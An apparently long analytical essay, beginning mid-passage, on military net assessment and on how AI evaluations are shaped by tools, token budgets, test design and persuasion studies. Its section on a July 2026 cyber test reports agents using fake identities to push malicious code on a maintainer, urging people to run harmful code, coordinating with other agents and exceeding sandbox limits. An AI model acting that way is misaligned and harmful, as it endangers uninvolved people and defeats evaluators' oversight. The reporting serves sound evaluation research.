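| Anti-aircraft guns | 24 | 56 | 1,344 | 1% |

The method adds up weapons as if each worked alone. If the division lost all its anti-aircraft guns, its score would fall by about 1%, whether or not enemy aircraft were overhead. Such a sum can't represent how Egypt's infantry depended on anti-aircraft missiles in 1973.

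The office's own assessment of Europe, completed in March 1978, used these scores. They showed the Pact's advantage in ground forces growing from 1.5:1 in 1965 to 1.85:1 in 1977. The ratio was a useful warning about the trend, but it left out air power, where both sides had come to think NATO was well ahead.

Soviet analysts also scored weapons, and some rated aircraft and ground weapons on the same scale. One Soviet article from 1989 valued an American F-16 fighter at 18 tanks, while another Soviet source from the same month valued an attack aircraft at only two or three tanks. If Soviet leaders believed anything like the higher figure, the balance probably looked much worse to them than an American would have guessed from the ratio of ground forces. This matters because deterrence depends on what the other side believes.

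Marshall wrote in 1986 that such scores helped with long-term trends but "clearly fail as predictors of outcomes". In 1992, the director of the Army agency that had produced the method wrote that nobody knew what the scores meant, so users could give them any meaning they liked.

### Do larger forces win?

Watts supports Marshall's view with two studies by the analyst Robert McQuie. The first covered 80 defeats in the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the failed attacks ended before the attacker had lost 4% of his men. Enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement, explained 64% of the defeats, while losses from enemy fire explained only 12%.

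The second study compared the numbers on each side in 571 battles since 1600. Defenders won 17% of the time when attackers outnumbered them by at least 4.6 to 1. But when attackers were outnumbered, defenders won only 45% of the time.

McQuie's figures show that a force ratio is a poor predictor when the analyst doesn't know about the attacker's other advantages, such as surprise or better troops. They don't support Watts's broader inference that force ratios very rarely decide battles, because commanders choose when to attack. A general with the smaller force usually attacks only if he has some such advantage, so the outnumbered attackers in the sample were not typical.

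Watts thinks crews' awareness is a better measure in air combat than the number of aircraft. Between December 1971 and January 1973, American and North Vietnamese fighters fought 112 engagements in which aircraft were lost. In 91 of them, the losing crew either never knew it was under attack or found out too late to respond. Awareness is much harder to count than aircraft, but analysts can study it by letting skilled opponents fight each other. In a large simulation in 1983, awareness again mattered more than the American side's new long-range missile, which most people had expected to dominate. Pilots on the other side worked out the missile's limits from public information, used their warning receivers to tell when radar was tracking them, and turned out of range.

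### How scenarios change the answer

The same score can lead to different conclusions about Europe. Suppose NATO has 100 points and the Pact 185, matching the 1977 ratio, and NATO spreads its forces evenly over eight sectors of the front, with 12.5 points in each. If the Pact matches NATO one for one in six sectors, it uses 75 points and can send the other 110 against the remaining two, where NATO has 25. That gives the Pact a local advantage of 4.4 to 1, well above the traditional rule of thumb that an attacker needs 3 to 1.

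Now suppose NATO recognises the main attack in time and moves a third of its strength from each quiet sector to the threatened ones. It then has 50 points there, and the Pact's advantage falls to 2.2 to 1. NATO has taken a risk in the quiet sectors, where it is now outnumbered 1.5 to 1, but by the same rule it can probably hold everywhere. The total scores haven't changed. The balance in the threatened sectors improved because of warning, speed of movement and governments willing to take the risk, none of which the score includes.

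American scholars debated such scenarios throughout the 1980s. John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly, because the terrain limited how many divisions they could concentrate in one place and NATO had enough forces to block them. Barry Posen's 1984 model tracked how many divisions each side would need as losses rose and the front grew longer. In the model, NATO could hold if he credited it with better support and air power, but it ran short of forces under assumptions that favoured the Pact. Scenario analysis made clear which assumptions people disagreed about, but did not resolve the disagreement.

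### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the US government tried a different remedy for bad estimates. After critics accused the CIA of underrating the Soviet Union, its director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts see the agency's secret evidence and write competing assessments. The agency's own estimators became Team A. Three outside panels covered missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet strategic aims, but "Team B" usually means the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

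Pipes's panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. It argued that the agency counted Soviet weapons carefully but assumed Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as Americans did, mainly as a deterrent. The panel believed Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Marshall had also complained about counting, but the panel did two things he had warned against in 1966. It treated Soviet arms programmes as parts of one coherent plan, and it relied heavily on Soviet doctrine to work out what the plan was. Its members were also already known for their dark view of Soviet aims, so the exercise added one alternative to the CIA's view when several were possible.

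Garthoff, in his retrospective on the estimates, judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The panel suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence that they had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so secretly. No such system came to light. Team A was also a poor standard for comparison, since the CIA's estimates in these years also exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

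After the Cold War, the Office of Net Assessment paid for interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. The interviewees confirmed that the Soviet military had made serious plans for fighting a nuclear war, as Pipes had thought. But they also described leaders who dreaded one, and arms manufacturers powerful enough to build weapons the armed forces had not asked for. Marshall's idea of competing organisations explains those unrequested weapons much better than Team B's idea of a master plan does.

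### How good was the office's record?

Outsiders can't easily judge the office because most of its important work is secret. They can't even establish how many net assessments it produced. Christopher Lawrence, whose institute once did research for the office, writes in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) that Marshall's last was apparently in 1991, but he is partly repeating what he had heard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a persistent critic, cited testimony by Marshall's successor, James Baker, that the office had not done one since 2007 (The Washington Times, 2020). But in a February 2020 letter to Grassley, Baker listed two large assessments since 2016 and many smaller products that met the official definition (Office of Net Assessment, 2020). He may have used different definitions in the testimony and the letter. Both large assessments were highly classified, and both included recommendations,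 which Marshall had wanted to avoid.

Grassley's interest began with the office's contracts with an academic, Stefan Halper. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that Halper had not documented interviews with the experts he had proposed to consult. Baker replied that the office reviewed all the work it bought but did not require peer review, because too much formality could discourage originality. His argument has some merit, since a panel of established experts would probably have rejected a paper on titanium submarines. But without peer review, it is harder for outsiders to tell an original idea from a bad one. Grassley later proposed an amendment ordering auditors to find out how much of the budget was spent on net assessment, but it failed, as he complained in the Congressional Record (2022).

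Defenders of net assessment point to its early warning about China. Bracken credits it with recognising Asia as an area of strategic competition in the 1980s, when few people in Washington were worried about it. An article from the think tank CNAS (2025) makes the same case, and adds that the office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. The warning looks impressive now, but the office commissioned about fifty studies a year in the late 2010s, and nobody has published a list of its forecasts that includes the failures. Without such a list, we can't tell from a few famous successes whether the office's judgment was better than other people's.

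Many of those who describe the office's successes also worked there. Andrew Krepinevich, who co-wrote the CNAS article, is a former staff member, and he and Watts wrote a sympathetic book about Marshall. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a biography by an Air Force officer, describes a loyal circle of former colleagues who call themselves "St. Andrew's Prep" and quietly protect Marshall's reputation. Schutte relied on interviews with Marshall and help from Watts. These writers know the work better than anyone, and some are frank about its limits, as Watts is about the scores. Lawrence, who was less close to the office, also offers a point in its favour. The office paid for his 2004 study of battlefield awareness, although the results gave only modest support to the "revolution in military affairs", an idea about new technology that Marshall had championed.

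Critics also argue that optimists such as Mearsheimer and Posen judged the European balance better than the Pentagon did. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact partly supports this, since it suggests the scores overvalued East European divisions whose governments had little popular backing. Marshall had written in 1966 that an analyst can't simply add up the forces of an alliance. His defenders can reply that the optimists' models gave too little weight to surprise and how slowly NATO governments might react. The two alliances never fought, so neither side can prove its case.

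### The order to close the office

On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment and the reassignment of its staff. His memo also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Closing it would save little, since it cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and make it more likely to misjudge China. Senator Chuck Grassley had pressed Hegseth to establish how many formal assessments the office had completed since 2007 and whether the Pentagon still needed it, according to his office's *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse*.

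In October 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank, with a smaller budget. Its director no longer seems to have Marshall's standing as a principal adviser to the secretary. In an August 2026 list of senior officials, the Department of Defense (2026) still classes the post as abolished and names nobody after Baker.

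## Tool use: what a test lets an AI agent reach

Andrew Marshall thought it made little sense to ask how much military power a country had without saying against whom and where. A score on an AI test needs similar qualification. An agent's result depends on the model, but also on the tools it can use, the scaffold that runs it and the amount of computing it may do before the evaluators stop it:

score = f(model, tools, scaffold, budget)

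A published score is usually the value of f for one combination of these, but people tend to quote it as a property of the model alone. This can lead them to overrate or underrate the model, though most of the recent evidence concerns scores that were too low.

### Gains without retraining

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It also recommends generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

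AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues reached similar figures in 2023 by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If those figures are right, a developer that tests a model without these techniques is in effect testing one trained with a small fraction of the compute.

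The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the old multiples may no longer hold. More recent work has focused on the computing budget, which evaluators can vary without changing the model.

### What larger budgets reveal

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. Evaluators often stop an agent after a set number of tokens. Until late 2025 the exact limit rarely mattered much, because agents on long tasks tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost without improving the results.

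That changed with models released from about November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget for each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

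The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4 points, and so would doubling it again to 200 million. The trend must end eventually, since no success rate can pass 100%, but gains had not levelled off within the range AISI tested.

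These budgets are well within an attacker's means. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. If a $10 run succeeds one time in twenty, an attacker pays about $200 per success on average, which could be a bargain for access to a company's network. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, so they have more reason to economise than the attackers whose abilities they are trying to estimate.

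AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the comparison to other subjects. For hacking, it used an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Test | Change in budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
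| The same tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| HealthBench, medical questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

A fixed token budget stops the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 2.5 million tokens would have seen only failures, even across twenty separate attempts totaling 50 million tokens.

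The token cap also makes AI seem to be improving more slowly, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months.

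### Where extra computing helps less

The study behind these results, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), shows why there is no single correct budget. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and deliberately used simple methods. They raised the token limit, let the agent replace older parts of its working record with a summary, and let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They regard the results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

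Allowing repeated answers helped on every benchmark, but other changes helped only on some. Many short attempts worked best on questions that a model answers in one go, such as medical ones, and worst on tasks where the agent had to build up progress inside a computer system, because each new attempt lost that progress.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared agents that were told whether each answer was correct with agents that received only an acknowledgement. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and one of the software benchmarks. Testing with this feedback could lead evaluators to overestimate how well an agent performs where feedback isn't available. For example, a patient who asks a model for medical advice has nobody to mark the first answer wrong and ask for another. Feedback is fairly realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker usually finds out whether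 a break-in has worked.

Other evidence also weighs against assuming that a larger budget always reveals much more. AISI notes that results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggest the gains might not continue on all software tasks. On roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors. Because the long runs depended on a scaffold that summarised earlier work, AISI also couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement in hacking came from the scaffold rather than the models.

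Project Naptime separated the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold more cleanly, because it kept GPT-4 Turbo and changed only the scaffold. But changing the software around a test doesn't always have such a large effect. When METR (2026) re-estimated the abilities of 14 models with a new set of tasks and a different testing system, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

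### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to express an agent's ability in one number. METR records how long skilled people take over each task, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

The horizon is the value of t at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. AISI's hacking horizons use 80%, which gives a shorter time for the same model, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

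In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results for public models on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. METR also added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended.

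These horizons are getting harder to measure partly because METR has been running out of long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes how she predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and she decided that she had been too cautious.

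But she did not take the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test, and for many of the longest tasks METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of more than 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The range also includes the 24 hours that Cotra had predicted for the end of the year, so the test could not show whether a model had already reached that level.

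New tasks of the necessary length are expensive. If two people were to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work before it tested any models.

Even with enough tasks, doubling a model's time horizon may not mean doubling its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming the straight-line relationship in METR's formula. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were almost no harder for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent growth has all been above 30 minutes, so it is more impressive than the same multiple would have been a few years ago.

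Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. METR found models weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, Newsroom America reports. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a program can mark the work, so evaluators who test only such work may overestimate how useful an agent would be in a job that requires judgment. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

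### What published tests leave out

Evaluators also decide what an agent can access, and most published tests of agent safety are quite restrictive. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of whether agents act safely. Two of its six categories directly concern what an agent can reach: how realistic the environment is and how wide a range of abilities the agent has in it. Most of the benchmarks used a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and restricted the agent to a limited set of actions.

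Li and colleagues found that the realism of the test environment systematically influenced how safe agents appeared to be. When they ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, the rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks cover different risks. A model might refuse a criminal's request and still fall for instructions hidden in a web page. But a reader who saw only one of the four rankings could easily conclude that a model was safe in general.

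The benchmarks also focus on outside pressure, such as a malicious user or a planted instruction, and more rarely test whether an agent does harm on its own while pursuing an ordinary goal. Some of those harms may appear only in long runs. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent summarises its earlier work to save space, it may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The long hacking tests relied on the same kind of summary, so a technique that draws out more ability can also change how carefully an agent behaves.

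*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make dangerous-capability results comparable between models. Its framework covers a person with general scientific knowledge, but no expertise or laboratory, who tries to get help from a commercial chatbot. It measures what the model knows about a dangerous subject, how well it resists repeated attempts to get past its restrictions, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Across 12 models, in chemistry and biology, these measures often diverged, and models with similar knowledge differed a great deal in how well they resisted.

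FUSE leaves out autonomous agents that work for long periods, coordination between agents, and action in the physical world. Jin and colleagues state these exclusions plainly and had good reason to keep the problem manageable. But a regulator could later read a profile labelled "dangerous capability" and forget that it covers only conversations. A small hacking pilot gave three models tools, but the framework still measures how far a model helps a human attacker, so it would not show what an agent might do to strangers while trying to finish a task its evaluators had set.

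### The cyber test of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. They traced it to a routine hacking evaluation in which an agent had begun to act against people outside the test. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what its investigators then found.

AISI compared an established cyber range with a new one by running seven models on both, 122 runs in all. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and the goal in such a test might be to find a protected piece of data.

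AISI had chosen permissive conditions because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download the tools they needed. A human attacker would have the internet too. Other evaluators commonly made the same choices.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. AISI called these actions unsanctioned. OpenAI explained that AISI used the word for OpenAI's model because the actions involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network, and the agent didn't need them to complete the task.

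| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also contacted other people and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found these messages and used accounts and files that the first agent had left behind.

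The table is not a reliable guide to how often each model misbehaves. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left. The other five models' clean records are also weaker evidence than they look. If those models shared the 44 runs about equally, each had around nine. A model that misbehaved in a similar way in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of completing nine without an incident.

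### What the incident shows

AISI supplied internet access, which its designers had thought of as a way to fetch tools. The same connection also let an agent open accounts and write to strangers, but they had not expected an agent to use it for that. The Israelis had similarly watched Egyptian troops practise with water hoses without recognising what the hoses were for.

AISI would not have found the problem from the ordinary score. A cyber range records how far an agent gets towards its target, so an agent that tries and fails to deceive a software maintainer can get the same score as one that gives up. AISI found out because general security monitoring picked up the data transfers. AISI had no system for watching what the agents did during the evaluation.

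Some earlier findings had suggested that agents would use their surroundings in unplanned ways. In April, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions. A week before the July alarm, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Neither finding involved attacks on the public. AISI has since said that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

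The incident is limited evidence about the agent's capability. It shows that, under these conditions, the agent could plan a campaign involving real people and keep it up for several days. Because the campaign failed, it doesn't show that the agent was good at persuasion, which evaluators have measured separately in controlled studies. The failure also doesn't show that the agent was harmless. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, a handful of attempts would probably all fail, but a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. AISI thought that the agent had come close to succeeding in several cases, and that the outcome had depended on a person being careful.

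The incident is at least as much evidence about behaviour, or what an agent will try without being asked. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI hadn't specifically told them not to, because it had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need the instruction.

The set-up partly caused this behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. A nearly impossible task may well push an agent towards more extreme methods. But the mistake can't explain everything, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed.

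### Did the agents think the people were real?

An agent in a simulated network has some reason to think the people it meets are simulated too. AISI said in August that it had mixed evidence on whether the agent in this incident believed that. The agent's belief affects what the incident implies for ordinary use, because attacking someone it takes for a fictional character is less alarming than knowingly attacking a real person.

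In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation as a full simulation at AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

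So an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether its behaviour would carry over to the real world. A model might sincerely mistake real people for simulated ones, or it might claim they are simulated as a convenient justification. Outside the laboratory, a mistaken agent could do as much damage as a deceitful one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for this case, since the agent had an open connection and its targets were real. The recommendation is harder to apply to a test in which the model correctly concludes that no real people are involved.

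Anthropic has described four other incidents in which a model's behavior was more excusable, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, so the evaluators' own list of what the agent could reach was wrong. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

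### Realistic access and safe testing

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and a review of how it designs evaluations. The review includes checking that the instructions are right and that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, though some security work remained.

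AISI's hacking tests used to include internet access by default, but staff must now justify it each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard. Live monitoring addresses the other weakness by catching incidents as they happen. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026) that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

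These changes make the tests safer but can make them less informative. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so if AISI lets an agent reach only a short list of approved download sites, it will learn less about what that attacker could do with the same model. AISI says it wants controls fine enough to keep the realism its evaluations need, but routes that nobody has thought of will be difficult to preserve.

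If AISI had restricted the agents in the July test to approved downloads from the beginning, no maintainer would have had to deal with the malicious code, but AISI would probably not have discovered that an agent would try to plant it. Learning this doesn't justify exposing people who never agreed to take part. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which seems the only defensible rule for a public body. Evaluators who follow it will lose some information, at least until they can build convincing substitutes for the parts of the internet they close off.

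AISI has begun to use such substitutes. In September it tested for similar attacks on software projects in simulation, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out without permission more often than the company's earlier models. The simulation put nobody outside the laboratory at risk, but a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Evaluators also still have to decide how much it matters if the model has guessed that the maintainer isn't real.

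## Persuasion: measuring opinions when the effect may lie elsewhere

An agent in AISI's July 2026 cyber test tried to talk real people into running harmful code, though the test wasn't designed to measure persuasion. Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people for an opinion before and after a conversation with a model. By this measure, AI models now beat expert human persuaders. But opinions are only a proxy, because much of the worry about persuasive AI is about what it could get people to do and its influence on those who talk to the same model every day.

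### The usual test

In a typical experiment, a participant rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The participant then talks with a model told to argue for the statement, or reads a text the model wrote, and rates the statement again. A control group chats with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should differ only in the conversation they had or the text they read.

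Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the persuasion group averages 62 and the control group 52. The effect is:

(62 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 10 points

Without a control group, the researchers would have reported 12 points and counted as persuasion a drift that happened anyway.

An average shift of 10 points can occur because everyone moved by 10 points, or because a fifth of the group moved by 50 while nobody else moved, so we can't infer from it that one person in ten changed sides.

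### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this test to find out which changes to a model matter most. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
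| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies (downloadable models only) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them came from how OpenAI trained the model after pretraining. Picking the best of several replies raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A developer who tested the small model without this step would have underestimated what a determined user could get out of it, just as evaluators who used a weak scaffold underestimated models' hacking ability.

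Personalisation never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used, which was less than many people had expected. But the models were given only the participant's first rating, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have far more information about them.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

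Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with all the best settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Models against expert persuaders

Earlier studies, including Salvi and colleagues' (2025) study of personalised debates with GPT-4, had suggested that models could match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents, including debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations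 in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

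An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers also held the models to roughly human speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

An evaluator could easily have imposed those limits from the start to make the contest fair, and would then have reported that AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater. That would have been accurate for short, slow messages, but people using a model for persuasion would have no reason to limit it this way. The experiment's rules also restricted the humans, who could not paste in prepared text as a real campaigner could.

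### From opinions to actions

A person can come to agree with a cause and still do nothing about it. So in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions came from British organisations and covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

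A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind it.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

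The explanation may lie in who responded. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If a conversation gets a supporter to sign, but that supporter rates the petition 6 out of 7 both before and after, the usual test of opinion change shows no effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but this is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated than it may seem. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

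In the contest with human experts, AI's advantage did extend from changing opinions to raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers whose firm had raised money for this charity for seven years gave 6.6 pence more. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that models outperformed people at writing donation appeals, with and without personalisation. It cites an earlier experiment in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised more money than unpersonalised ones. But the unpersonalised conversations were about an unrelated topic, so the comparison can't show how much personalisation helped.

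### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had talked with the AI or the human experts to rate the political statements again. Of these, 2,782 did so, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

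The 2025 study found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, about one ten-thousandth of it would remain after ten months. The follow-up found that about a seventh remained. So the effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues.

The donors got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it the donors gave. But the first donation had already gone to the charity. A persuader who wants a signature, a payment or a vote needs the effect to last only until the person acts.

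### Relationships and repeated contact

The participants in these experiments were talking to strangers. People often take advice from a friend or a doctor that they would ignore from a canvasser, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already trusts. But trust could also make AI more influential than the experiments suggest. Someone who consults the same assistant every day may come to treat it more like a doctor than a canvasser, and someone who relies on it for comfort might follow its advice without hearing any argument. The experiments can't measure this effect because they used ten-minute discussions of public policy.

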